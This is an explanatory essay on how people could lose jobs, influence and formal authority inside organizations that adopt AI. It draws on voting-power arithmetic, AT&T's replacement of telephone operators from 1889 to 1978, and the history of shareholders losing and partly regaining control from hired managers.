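# How people could be sidelined step by step inside organizations that use AI

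## What it means to be replaced inside an organization that carries on

People are replaced inside an organization when AI systems take over their work and decisions while the organization keeps its name, owners and output. Unlike the closing of a factory or the collapse of a trade, this can happen without anything visibly ending. Economists and organization theorists study when such replacement pays. Some researchers on AI risk ask more broadly whether people will keep any real say over the institutions they live under if the same thing happens in firms, public agencies and other groups at once.

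The process can look ordinary. In an invented example, an insurer's claims department has 40 handlers, and four leave or retire each year. The manager dismisses nobody but fills each vacancy with an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. The agent reads the claim, asks for missing photographs, checks the policy and proposes a payment. After five years, 20 people work beside 20 agents. After ten, no human handlers remain, and customers still get letters on the same letterhead.

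In its middle years this department is a *hybrid collective*, an organized group, such as a firm, agency, team or volunteer project, whose people and AI systems share its work and decisions. The manager is carrying out *within-collective substitution*, in which machines take over the tasks or decisions of human members while the organization itself carries on. The manager does this through *attrition*, shrinking the workforce by not replacing those who leave or retire. Attrition spares the *incumbents*, the people who hold the roles when the organization introduces the machine. The people who lose out are those the insurer would have hired later, and they will probably never know it.

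People can also lose their place in claims handling without the old insurer replacing anyone. A rival might open with ten staff and several hundred AI agents, charge less and take the old insurer's customers. This is *between-collective replacement*, in which an organization that relies on people loses ground or gives way to one that relies on them less. The threat of such a rival also gives the manager a good reason to keep filling vacancies with agents.

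Each of the manager's choices can be sensible. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a formal model of how a hierarchy divides its tasks, AI takes over a task when its risk-adjusted cost is lower than a person's. A manager can apply that rule to each vacancy without ever asking how much say people will end up having in the department. The model doesn't imply that AI replaces everyone, since structures that mix people and AI can persist, but replacement can come in jumps when costs cross a threshold. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) models workers who can observe something of their neighbours' effort, and finds that permanent replacement may be less profitable than rotating AI through different projects or shifts. In its three-worker team, the best strategy never replaces the middle worker, who links the other two.

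Employers also have a reason to keep people where there is *complementarity*, which means a person and a machine achieve more together than either does alone. Competition between groups can sometimes reward restraint in using AI too. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) treats AI use as a problem in cultural evolution. Efficient AI can displace slow, exploratory human work and reduce the variety that later innovation needs, but selection between groups can favour a way of using AI that preserves cumulative progress. This result depends on strong boundaries between groups, and on light AI use reducing human variety only slightly. Insurers that hire each other's staff and copy each other's software may not have strong enough boundaries.

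### Tasks, headcount, influence and formal authority

The claims handlers can lose four different things, and they can lose them years apart.

AI usually takes over tasks before the number of staff falls. For example, an agent drafts the letters and a handler checks them, which may well improve the handler's job. The department shrinks only when somebody leaves and no person replaces them.

*Influence* is harder to see. It means how much a group's decisions would change if its human members wanted something different. Suppose the handlers came to think the company was too harsh on flood victims. With 40 people reading the files, payments would change because the handlers would settle doubtful cases generously, argue with the manager, and perhaps refuse to send certain letters. With a dozen people approving several hundred agent decisions a day, the same change of heart might alter very little.

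*Formal authority* is the right on paper to decide, sign, vote or own, whether or not it changes what happens. It can long outlast influence, as with the dozen remaining handlers, who still sign every payment. The order in which people lose posts, influence and formal authority can vary. Ten people who write the rules that the agents follow may have more influence than the 40 ever had. A department that keeps every post but approves whatever the software recommends has lost influence.

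People held formal authority without influence long before AI. In the early European council of ministers, Luxembourg's minister had one vote. A decision took 12 votes and every other country had an even number, so Luxembourg's vote could never change the result, as Numbers and Shapes' *Voting power* explains.

Machines can hold formal authority as well. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that an AI system named SKAI had become an independent member of its board, with voting rights. The fund's web page, *Board of Directors*, lists SKAI as one of eight members and gives its joining date as 26 September 2025. SKAI analyses the board's decisions back to 2008, and its advice to the seven human members could influence outcomes far more than its own vote does. But the government is the fund's sole shareholder and decides who sits on the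 board, so people can presumably take the seat back.

### A committee of nine

Influence can fall much faster than headcount. The following committee is an illustration with simple assumptions, and no real board works quite like it.

A group of nine decides by majority, so five votes carry a proposal. Some members are AI systems that always vote as a block, as they might if they all ran on the same model. Each person votes for or against the block's option by coin toss. How often does that option lose?

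With four AI seats, the block needs one more vote to win, so it loses only if all five people vote against it, a 1 in 32 chance. With three AI seats, the block loses if at least five of the six people vote against it, which happens in seven of the 64 equally likely combinations of votes. The other rows are calculated the same way. The last column gives the chance that one particular person's vote decides the outcome, assuming the block is equally likely to take either side.

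| AI seats | People | People defeat the block's option | One person's vote decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 93 in 256 (36%) | 35 in 128 (27%) |
| 2 | 7 | 29 in 128 (23%) | 15 in 64 (23%) |
| 3 | 6 | 7 in 64 (11%) | 5 in 32 (16%) |
| 4 | 5 | 1 in 32 (3%) | 1 in 16 (6%) |
| 5 | 4 | never | never |

Between the first AI seat and the fourth, the number of people falls by just over a third, but their chance of defeating the block falls by more than 90%. The fifth appointment removes their remaining chance, although it looks the same as the first four to whoever makes the appointments.

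The five people beside four AI seats are still a majority, and they would win every vote if they met beforehand and voted together. They could still recover what they have lost up to that point by organizing. Once there are four people beside five AI seats, the people will lose even if they all agree, unless someone changes the rules or the membership.

These results depend mostly on the assumption that the AI members vote as a block. If each AI member voted by its own coin toss, any person still on the committee would decide the result 27% of the time, however many of the other members were AIs. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on mixed groups, describes a tendency for AI collectives to become homogeneous while people keep their idiosyncrasies. This makes block voting plausible, though a tendency is weaker than the perfect agreement assumed in the table.

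It also matters who chooses the block's option. If the chief executive writes the instructions for all the AI seats, influence has moved from the committee's members to one person. That is a different problem from humans losing influence over the organization altogether, and perhaps an easier one to reverse.

### The older work on voting blocs

This arithmetic comes from the study of voting power. In *Voting Power Measurement*, Felsenthal and Machover (2004) trace the field's history back to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787. Martin feared that each state's representatives would vote as a bloc and that the large states would combine against the small. His fear did not come true, as party, region and economic interest divided the representatives far more than state lines did. AI systems that hold several seats might also not vote as a bloc.

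Lionel Penrose, a British researcher in genetics and psychiatry, gave the first proper mathematical account of voting power in 1946, when the new United Nations had drawn attention to voting among unequal countries. Penrose defined a voter's power as the amount by which their chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half, because someone with no influence is on the winning side half the time by luck. Penrose also calculated the power of a "resolute" bloc, whose members always vote together, among "indifferent" voters, who vote at random. The nine-seat committee has this structure, and its four-seat block wins 31 times in 32, which exceeds one half by 15/32. In a 1952 book, Penrose doubled the measure so that it runs from zero to one, and the block scores 15/16 on that scale.

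Few people noticed, and in 1965 John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, arrived at much the same idea by counting. *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (Banzhaf, 1968) restates his method, which is to list every way the members could vote and find the fraction in which a given member could change the outcome by switching sides. The five people in the committee can vote in 32 ways. The four-seat block could change the result in 30 of them, all except the two in which the people are unanimous, and 30/32 is again 15/16.

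Banzhaf criticized weighted voting in American local government. Lumen Learning's *Weighted Voting* gives the example of the Nassau County board in New York, where the three districts with the most votes had 31, 31 and 28. Any two of them made a majority, so North Hempstead's 21 votes could never change a result. New York's highest court accepted this reasoning in a case about other county boards. It held that a legislator's power should be judged by the ability to affect whether a measure passes, rather than by the number of votes the legislator may cast.

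Both measures describe power built into the rules. Banzhaf said explicitly that a person's actual ability to affect a particular vote depends on much else, such as party loyalties or intimidation. Penrose defended treating votes as coin tosses by arguing that future decisions are hard to predict, so voting is more random than it looks to the voter. For a real committee, this assumption could be wrong in either direction, because people who usually agree with each other will beat the block more often than the table suggests, and people who defer to the machines will beat it less often.

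Felsenthal and Machover stress that the total influence of a committee's members is not fixed. In a committee of nine people who each vote by coin toss, the members' scores on the zero-to-one scale add up to about 2.5. If AIs that vote as a block take four of the seats, the block's score and those of the five remaining people add up to 1.25. The people have lost more influence than the AIs have gained, so measuring only AI influence would understate the human loss.

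James Coleman made the other point in 1971, when he distinguished a member's power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. If the committee of nine had to be unanimous, the one remaining person could block any proposal but could pass nothing without the votes of all eight AI seats. A rule that a human must sign off on every decision similarly gives people the power to prevent action but not to initiate it.

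### When replacement becomes disempowerment

*Disempowerment* means that people lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes. It is relative if they stay well off and absolute if they cannot meet basic needs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to whole economies.

Losing a job does not by itself mean being sidelined. A claims handler who takes a pension or finds work elsewhere can still vote, own property, sign contracts and sue the insurer. Even a claims department with no human staff may remain under human influence if human managers set its rules, human regulators can fine it and customers can go to a competitor. A severe loss of income is a harm in itself and weakens a person's position in other ways, but it can happen in a society whose people still control their institutions.

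Replacement would become disempowerment, in the sense used here, only if people lost influence along with their jobs, including in the places where they might otherwise seek a remedy. If the regulator's reviewers, the competing insurers and the ombudsman's office have all filled their vacancies with AI too, an unhappy customer or a displaced worker has nowhere to take a complaint where a person could change the result.

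Being replaced in this way might still be temporary. Reversing it requires somebody with the authority to reassign the work, people who still know how to do it, and an organization that can afford the change even if cheaper rivals don't follow. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence over civilization's direction, with no realistic means of ever restoring it. Depending on machines or delegating to them for a time does not meet this definition, since people delegate all the time and keep the ability to revise the arrangement. They also describe a possible route to disempowerment, in which delegations that are each reasonable could together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions, until people keep their formal authority but lose their influence. They argue that evidence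 of a severe loss is not enough to show that it is permanent.

The remaining question is under what conditions many small replacements, each sensible locally, add up to a loss that people cannot reverse. No one can answer it by looking at a single vacancy in the claims department.

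## How the Bell System replaced its telephone operators, 1889–1978

American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) is the best documented case of a large organization replacing the core of its workforce with machines. For most of the twentieth century it ran the main US telephone network, the Bell System, through regional operating companies. By the early 1920s it was the country's largest employer, and about half its staff were telephone operators, nearly all of them women. Over the following decades AT&T automated most of the operators' work while its number of customers grew.

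The operators' main task was switching, or connecting one caller's line to another's. When a caller lifted the receiver, a light came on at the exchange. An operator asked for the number and plugged a cord into the right socket or passed the call to a colleague who could reach it. At busy times she might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour. She also timed calls and wrote tickets for billing. *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019) adds that early operators took messages, gave out sports scores and sent for the police or a doctor in an emergency.

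Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented the first mechanical switching system in 1889. According to industry legend, the local operator was married to a rival undertaker and kept sending him Strowger's calls. In later versions, each turn of a dial on the caller's telephone sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of selectors until the circuit was complete.

AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, thirty years after Strowger's invention. Price dates AT&T's first fully automated office to December 1921. About a third of Bell telephones had dial service by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but the last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, did not close until June 1978.

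For a long time this did not show in the national headcount. By Price's figures, the number of operators in the country grew from about 178,000 in 1920 to 342,000 in the middle of the century, because people were making so many more calls. By 1960 it had fallen below 250,000. In 1964 the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker thought the decline might be nearly over, because she expected no machine in the foreseeable future to handle the operators' more complicated calls. Bell installed its first permanent electronic switching system the next year, and by 1984 only 40,000 operators remained.

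### Why one task was so hard to replace

AT&T was slow to automate, even though it had plenty of capital, made its own equipment, and knew about Strowger's switch. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used the company's archives to work out why.

Bell was slow to replace its operators partly because the early machines were no better. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s produced no real savings, and mechanical switching did not match the operators' speed and accuracy until about 1917. Bell's managers also liked the personal service operators gave, and Price notes that these managers saw dialling as work pushed onto the customer.

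Meanwhile the manual system was becoming harder to run. A network with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections, so big cities needed more operators, and each operator had more to learn. In 1917 AT&T's engineers recommended mechanical switching for large cities, and expected it to cut the number of operators needed there by 70–80%. In a 1930 memo, the company warned that if growth continued, it would need most of the young women in American cities as operators.

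But AT&T couldn't just put a good switch into an exchange, because it had built its business around operators. Customers' telephones had no dials, and their numbers began with the name of an exchange, which nobody could dial until the company put letters next to the digits. Without operators, the company needed other ways to time calls, write billing tickets and help people who misdialled. It had to print new directories, rewire or even replace buildings, hire maintenance staff and teach the public to dial. Its accountants had to account for large fixed investments instead of wages, and regulators had to approve any change in prices. The final change from manual to dial service, called a cutover, took only minutes, but preparing one exchange for it typically took two or three years.

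Feigenbaum and Gross call switching an *integral task*, one that enters into all of a firm's other activities. In their model, each activity requires the integral task and one task of its own, and people or machines can do either. Using a machine for a task reduces the activity's cost by α/2. The firm also saves β when both tasks use the same technology, because they are then compatible. An activity therefore costs 1 − β if people do both tasks, 1 − α/2 if a machine does only the integral task, and 1 − α − β if machines do both.

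So if β is larger than α/2, replacing only the operators raises costs, even if the machines are free. The table shows an invented example with ten activities, α = 0.2 and β = 0.15. The model also multiplies the total by the number of activities, to reflect the difficulty of running a complicated business.

| What the firm automates | Cost per unit sold | Tasks it must pay to automate |
|---|---|---|
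| Nothing | 85 | 0 |
| The integral task only | 90 | 1 |
| The integral task and all ten others | 65 | 11 |

This firm should either keep its operators or change everything. At 1,000 for each task automated, changing everything costs 11,000. It saves 20 on each unit, so it pays only if the firm sells more than 550 units (ignoring any extra sales from lower prices). A better machine, a cheaper one or a bigger market can each make the change worthwhile. The need for tasks to fit together holds replacement back, but it also means that much changes at once when replacement comes.

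Feigenbaum and Gross did not estimate α or β for AT&T, so their model shows how interdependence can cause delay, but not how many of the ninety years it accounts for. Their archival evidence that the company had to change so much else is stronger support for interdependence as a cause of the delay.

Another possible explanation is that AT&T was a regulated monopoly with little reason to cut costs. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt this, because regulation let the company use spending on equipment to justify higher prices, which made mechanical switches more attractive. State-run telephone services were also slow. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and in Australia the change took from 1912 to 1991. It is unclear whether strong competition would have made AT&T automate faster.

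### Why small towns waited longest

Interdependence explains the delay in the thirty years before Norfolk better than the delay in the sixty years after it. By the 1920s AT&T had working switches and was developing a standard routine for installing them. The remaining delay was mainly due to the size of local markets.

The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the savings from automatic switching grow in the same way, so a city with 100 times as many subscribers as a village would save about 10,000 times as much. Adoption was consistent with this assumption. Of the 50 largest cities in their sample, 98% had at least some dial service by 1940, compared with 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of the smaller ones. Santa Catalina had only about 2,000 residents when it switched to dial.

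Market size explains the order in which AT&T automated better than it explains which companies automated first. The independent telephone companies that competed with Bell brought automatic switching to small towns first. A small exchange often couldn't afford operators at night, so a machine could be worth having there even if it saved little on each call.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about why AT&T finally automated. Price thinks rising wages during and after the First World War were probably the most important cause. Feigenbaum and Gross find that AT&T was no more likely to automate early in cities where more young women had jobs, a rough sign of a tight labour market. Both could be right, since AT&T might have started automating because of high wages but chosen where to go first based on market size.

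### What happened to the operators

In a second study, *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) examined how the change affected the women who held these jobs and those who would have taken them later. They dated the cutovers from AT&T records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They then used census data from 1910 to 1940 to compare cities before and after their cutovers with cities that still had manual service. The main sample has 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, and 261 of those cities had a cutover by 1940.

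The comparison works best if the timing of the changeover had little to do with the local job market. Some of the timing looks arbitrary. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, changed over in 1939. Larger cities tended to change over earlier, so the study adjusts for population.

Individual women were harder to follow because most changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on the genealogy site FamilySearch to link more than 27,000 operators to their records in the census ten years later. They compared these operators with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods. They could follow only about one operator in six, and weighted the results to make the sample more representative.

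Operators whose city had a cutover were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators ten years later, a drop of about a third from the usual rate. Few of them found other work in the telephone industry. Women over 25 did worst, and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among operators of all ages who still had jobs, those who had been through a cutover were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

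Census records taken ten years apart show little about the years in between. The US Women's Bureau surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities and found that a year later 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs in other industries. Many had been unemployed for a while and then earned less.

AT&T could have made many of these job cuts by attrition. Up to 40% of its operators left each year. At the highest rate, an exchange that stopped hiring two years before its cutover might have kept only 36 of every 100 operators, if all were equally likely to leave. The company also took on temporary operators in the months before a cutover. But older operators were much more likely to stay, so high average turnover did little to protect them.

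### The women who came later

After a cutover, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50–80% almost immediately. The study focuses on white, American-born women because AT&T hired few others and employed no Black operators until after 1940. A typical city lost nearly 2% of the jobs held by young women in this group. Because turnover among operators was so high, the loss may have closed off a first job for 10–15% of the women in the most affected age groups.

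Yet young women's employment rate hardly changed. It rose by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. That margin is slightly too wide to rule out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs, but the growth of other occupations makes such a fall less likely. For every 100 young women in work, there were about 1.5 fewer operators after a cutover, 0.8 more restaurant workers and 0.5 more typists and secretaries. The youngest women were more likely to take restaurant jobs, which paid less.

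Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries or typists before. Feigenbaum and Gross give the example of a doctor who hires a stenographer to take notes on patients. They think employers found new uses for workers whom the telephone company no longer wanted. They found no clear fall in wages, though their data could not rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

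This recovery depended on employers wanting more workers. Young women's employment did fall after cutovers in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest. Cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, which mostly employed men, also seem to have created fewer new jobs for young women.

Unlike in the invented claims department, the loss at AT&T fell mostly on the operators already working there. Women who had not yet started work usually found other jobs. But AT&T was automating only one occupation, which at its peak employed only about 4% of working women in the affected group. New workers could take typing jobs because machines had not taken over typing as well. If AI takes over telephone work, typing and note-taking within the same few years, the next cohort may find it much harder to get work.

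### What the operators could decide

The operators had very little influence over AT&T to lose. Managers of the regional companies decided whether and when each exchange would switch to dial service, and regulators influenced prices. Company unions had replaced the operators' independent unions by the early 1920s. Cities where operators had unionized before then were, if anything, more likely to have dial service by 1940, although this link is weak in some comparisons. Union representatives later argued against AT&T's executives at congressional hearings, but the company continued to automate.

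An operator had some discretion over individual calls. She could look for someone who wasn't answering or, if the story about Strowger is true, send a customer to her husband's business. Operators could also strike, and some did before 1920. An automatic exchange removed this discretion and much of the bargaining power of a strike, because local calls went through without an operator.

The people who ran AT&T lost nothing comparable. A mechanical switch connected whatever number the caller dialled and made no decisions about prices, staff or investment. Feigenbaum and Gross found that the number of managers in local telephone companies rose slightly after cutovers to mechanical switching, and that each managed about 13 fewer workers on average. AT&T is therefore strong evidence of how an organization can replace its workers, but much weaker evidence about whether people can lose control of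 the organization itself.

### Would general-purpose AI be faster?

Strowger's switch could connect calls but couldn't write a bill or answer a confused customer, so AT&T had to find a separate solution for each of those jobs. An AI agent might be able to do several of them, and could also help programmers rewrite the billing software. Callers might not have to learn anything new, because they could ask for what they wanted in ordinary speech, as they had with an operator.

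If AI reduced the cost of automating each task in the table's example from 1,000 to 100, the firm would need to sell only 55 units, instead of 550, for full automation to save money. Phone companies would have much less reason to delay automation in the small markets that kept their operators for decades.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to expect faster change. It models work as a sequence of steps. A person must check the result whenever AI hands work back, so if AI does several steps in a row, a person checks only the last one. Suppose a data scientist already has AI draft a report, then checks the draft. Having AI run the analysis as well adds no further check, though it makes an error more likely. Giving AI the analysis can therefore be cheaper even if a person would be the better choice for that step alone.

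In this model, interdependence between tasks can lead a firm to give more of them to AI, whereas at AT&T it mostly protected the operators at first. Change can also be sudden, because small improvements in AI may have little effect until it is reliable enough to handle a longer chain of steps, when the firm reassigns several at once. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) reach a similar result in *O-Ring Automation* with a different model, in which the quality of the product depends on the quality of every task multiplied together. They also find that workers' income can rise while automation is partial, because people can spend more time on the remaining tasks.

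Some early evidence suggests that people use AI for chains of adjacent steps. Demirer and colleagues combined data on AI use with descriptions of the order in which workers do their tasks. AI-executed steps were next to each other far more often than expected by chance, and among similar steps, AI was more likely to do those whose neighbours it also did. For many occupations a language model had to supply the task order, but the pattern also appeared in business processes that practitioners had documented. These are correlations from an early stage of adoption, and they don't measure how long a whole organization takes to change.

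Some of AT&T's obstacles would slow AI too. A company still has to get regulators' approval, win over its customers and replace physical equipment. People may also keep some tasks long after machines have taken over most of them. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which automation improves as data accumulate. In the model, even where machines eventually do everything, the share of tasks left to people shrinks ever more slowly, following a power law. If that share were inversely proportional to time, for example, and fell from 10% to 5% over ten years, it would take another twenty years to reach 2.5%.

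General-purpose AI probably shortens the delay most in office work, where the neighbouring tasks are also digital and there is little equipment to replace. It could also affect workers' influence more directly than the telephone switch did. For example, a data scientist who checks only the finished report may never learn which data the AI left out of the analysis, or have a chance to object.

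## How shareholders lost control to hired managers and regained some of it, 1930s–2000s

People formally in charge of an organization can lose control of it to the people who do its work. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) traces the classic model of bureaucracy to *Economy and Society* by the German sociologist Max Weber, published posthumously in 1921/22. Weber argued there that a ruler who gives orders to trained officials is like an amateur facing experts, because the officials know the files and the rules.

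Rulers depend on such officials because they do the work better. In his chapter on bureaucracy, reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, Weber wrote that bureaucracy was better than older kinds of administration in the way that machines were better than hand production. He thought it was faster, more precise and often cheaper, even compared with unpaid service by local notables, and that large private companies were the strictest bureaucracies. He also thought an established bureaucracy was extremely hard to destroy. Beetham (1997), in *Bureaucracy*, quotes his remark that "the dictatorship of the official is on the advance". Weber described the individual official, however, as a small cog that only the people at the very top could start or stop. A ruler could therefore keep the power to stop the officials' work but still have to trust them about what they were doing.

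### Who controlled the 200 largest companies?

In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* that the owners of American business had lost control to hired managers. AT&T was one of their main examples. Means had already published the central figures in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931).

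Means defined control as the actual power to choose a company's board of directors. He examined who held that power in the 200 largest non-financial US corporations, which owned nearly half of all non-financial corporate wealth at the end of 1929.

| Who held control | Share of companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 44% | 58% |
| Owners of a minority of the shares | 23% | 14% |
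| A group using a legal device | 21% | 22% |
| Owners of nearly all the shares | 6% | 4% |
| Owners of a majority | 5% | 2% |
| A receiver | 1% | negligible |

The most common legal device for controlling the very large companies was a pyramid, in which an investor owns just over half of one company, which owns just over half of another, and so on. Each layer roughly halves the stake the investor needs to control the company at the bottom. The Van Sweringen brothers invested less than $20 million in a pyramid that gave them control of eight railroads with assets of over $2 billion.

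A shareholder with a minority of the votes can control a company because the other shareholders' votes largely cancel out, the reason Penrose gave when he studied blocs among voters who vote at random. Suppose one person has 15% of the votes, and 10,000 others share the rest equally and vote by coin toss. The others' votes for and against will usually differ by less than 2% of the total, so the person with 15% wins almost every time. Means generally required a stake of about 20% before he counted a company as under minority control. Where nobody had a large enough stake, he usually concluded that management was in control.

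Managers could control a company without owning a large block of its stock, because stockholders signed over their votes. Few stockholders attended the annual meeting. The rest could either abstain or sign a proxy, a form that gave their votes to a committee chosen by the management. The managers could therefore practically name their own successors. Means thought the closest parallel was the Catholic Church, where the pope selects the cardinals and they select the next pope.

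Stockholders also had little reason to check on the managers. The largest stockholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad, an employees' provident and loan association, held only 0.34% of the shares, and the 20 largest together held 2.7%. Suppose an investigation of the managers would have cost $100,000 and raised the total value of the shares by $10 million. If the association had paid for it alone, its own shares would have gained $34,000, leaving it $66,000 worse off. Managers also knew far more about the business than any outsider, and before federal disclosure rules arrived in 1935, a stockholder might not even know who the other large owners were. The people in control could also defend themselves at the company's expense.

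In 1929, John D. Rockefeller Jr. struggled to remove Colonel Stewart, the chairman of the Standard Oil Company of Indiana, even though Rockefeller held 14.5% of the votes and had effectively controlled the company for years. When he asked Stewart to resign, Stewart refused and denied him the use of the company's system for collecting proxy votes. Rockefeller hired eminent lawyers, wrote to the stockholders at considerable expense, and won by about 5.5 million votes to 3 million. His own shares supplied only about 1.3 million of those votes, so he would have won without them. His fame and his campaign probably mattered more, and few other stockholders could have matched them.

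Besides worrying about stockholders' profits, Berle and Means feared that managers who did not have to answer to stockholders would not have to answer to the wider public either, with serious consequences for American democracy (Mizruchi, 2004, *Berle and Means revisited*).

### How much control had owners really lost?

Means had reasonably reliable information for less than two-thirds of the companies and called many of his classifications careful guesses. In their review of the later research, *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, Cheffins and Bank (2009) point out that only 21 companies clearly met his test for management control. In other cases, he presumed management control or traced a company's control to a corporate stockholder that its own managers controlled.

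Later researchers reached opposite conclusions, sometimes from the same data. In 1940 a federal committee with much better records found a centre of control in 139 of the 200 largest companies. The economist Robert Gordon re-examined its figures and noticed that many of its controlling groups combined the holdings of several families. He estimated that fewer than a third of the companies had a small, compact group whose own shares gave it control.

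Estimates also depend heavily on how large a stake counts as control. Robert Larner set the threshold at 10% and found that 85% of the 200 largest companies had no controlling owner in 1963. Jean-Marie Chevalier set it at 5% and found that just over half of the 200 largest manufacturers had a controlling owner in 1965. Cheffins and Bank conclude that ownership and control were never completely separated, but that the typical very large American company has had no dominant shareholder since at least the 1960s.

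All these studies measure who could have chosen the board, not how much owners influenced what companies did. Owners may have lost less influence than control, because managers seem to have often done what owners would have done anyway. The conglomerate mergers of the 1960s, in which companies bought unrelated businesses, are some evidence of this. Many family firms, whose owners were still in charge, made the same kind of purchases, and the stock market welcomed most of these mergers at the time, although critics later blamed them on managers whom nobody was watching.

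### Burnham's prediction and Orwell's reply

The American political writer James Burnham went much further than Berle and Means in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941). According to George Orwell's summary in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946), Burnham predicted that business executives, technicians, bureaucrats and soldiers, whom he called "managers", would eliminate the capitalist class, crush the workers and abolish private property. They would then rule a world of a few great super-states.

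Orwell agreed that power had been moving towards such people for about fifty years and that individual shareholders mattered less. But he showed that Burnham's specific predictions had failed. Burnham had expected Germany to win the war and not to attack the Soviet Union until it had beaten Britain. A few years later, when Soviet armies were advancing, Burnham claimed they were close to conquering all of Eurasia. Orwell thought Burnham was each time "predicting a continuation of the thing that is happening", and that he expected societies to change faster than they do.

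Orwell admitted that these mistakes did not disprove the underlying theory. Like Burnham, he assumed capitalism would end, calling it "obviously doomed". Neither man expected shareholders in the United States to take back some of the control they had lost, as they did forty years later.

### The takeovers of the 1980s

Before 1980, American managers were generally loyal to the company rather than to its shareholders, and boards rarely challenged these managers. Unhappy shareholders usually just sold their shares. But if enough of them sold, the share price fell and the whole company became cheaper for somebody else to buy.

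In a hostile takeover, a bidder offers to buy shares directly from the shareholders without the managers' agreement. A bidder who gets a majority can elect a new board and replace the managers. Each shareholder only has to decide whether to sell, without organizing or investigating anything. The bidder does have a reason to investigate, because somebody who bought the whole Pennsylvania Railroad could have kept all of the $10 million gain in the earlier example, instead of 0.34% of it.

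Nearly half of all major US corporations received a takeover offer in the 1980s. Many others sold off businesses or borrowed money to buy back their own shares, to make themselves less attractive to raiders. In a leveraged buyout, investors took a company private with borrowed money, and debt typically made up more than 80% of its capital. The managers then had to find cash to pay the interest, and the investors on the board watched them closely. Chief executives also stood to gain or lose more, because their average share of the company rose from 1.4% to 6.4%.

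Buyouts generally raised operating profits, but about a third of those completed after 1985 defaulted because the buyers had borrowed too much. The Campeau company, for example, bought Federated Department Stores for $7.67 billion in 1988. Federated became about $1.6 billion more valuable than it would have been if it had only kept pace with the stock market, but it was still worth far less than Campeau had paid, and Campeau went bankrupt. Most of the benefit had gone to Federated's former shareholders.

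Managers fought back with lawsuits and political campaigns, and hostile bids became more expensive and less common in the 1990s. But by then shareholders had other ways to put pressure on managers. Large institutional investors, such as pension and mutual funds, increased their share of the stock market from under 30% in 1980 to over 50% in 1996. In 1992 federal regulators made it easier for shareholders to talk to each other. Previously, a shareholder had to file a detailed statement before approaching more than ten others about opposing management.

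Companies also began to give managers more of their pay in shares and options, which gave them a reason to cooperate. Shares and options made up less than 20% of chief executives' pay in 1980 and almost 50% in 1994. In 1997 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives that had long opposed hostile takeovers, declared that management's paramount duty was to shareholders.

Shareholders regained only part of their control. Small stockholders like those of 1929 did not regain it, since fund managers, who are also hired experts, now cast many of the votes. Studies of shareholder activism found at best small effects on companies' value. Cheffins and Bank cite the collapse of Lehman Brothers and other financial companies in 2008 as a sign that managers could still escape effective supervision.

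### Why the owners could come back

Shareholders never lost the legal right to elect the board or to sell their shares. They made little use of their votes for about fifty years, but courts and company officers still recognized their right to elect the board, so a bidder who bought a majority of the votes could dismiss the managers.

A bidder also needed someone else who could run the company. Business schools and rival firms kept producing experienced managers, so the owners did not have to learn to run the company themselves. They only had to choose between managers, whose results they could roughly compare using share prices and profits.

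Finally, bidders could buy control of companies on the market. By the 1980s pension funds had built up huge amounts of capital, and bidders could borrow billions of dollars by issuing high-risk "junk" bonds. Deregulation and new technology had also widened the gap between what many companies earned and what they could have earned, which made control worth buying. Shareholders had held their legal rights all along, so these changes better explain why they regained some control when they did.

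### What if the experts were AI systems?

If a company's board handed most of its managers' work to AI systems and later regretted it, the owners would probably keep their legal rights, at least on paper. Dismissing an AI system may even be easier than dismissing Colonel Stewart, since an AI system has no employment contract and no supporters among the stockholders. But owners must know when to use their rights. If their analysts, auditors and lawyers also rely on AI, the owners would be relying on one AI system to judge another's work. This is one reason people dispute the claim that owning capital will keep them in control.

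Rival experts are less certain to remain available. Competing AI companies could offer a replacement quickly, unless the old supplier held the only usable copy of the company's data and procedures. But changing supplier would achieve little if the available systems all made the same mistakes, perhaps because they were built on the same model. It would be like replacing one member of the nine-seat committee's AI block with another. Human managers would be an alternative only if some people were still learning the job, and attrition would have removed many of the junior posts in which they used to learn it.

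The market for control would still exist for companies with traded shares, but ministries, courts and regulators have never had one. Voters can replace a minister, but Weber would have expected the new minister to be an amateur compared with the officials too. Even in business, takeovers mainly correct poor returns. If an AI-run company earned high profits while ignoring something else its owners cared about, its share price would give bidders no reason to take it over.

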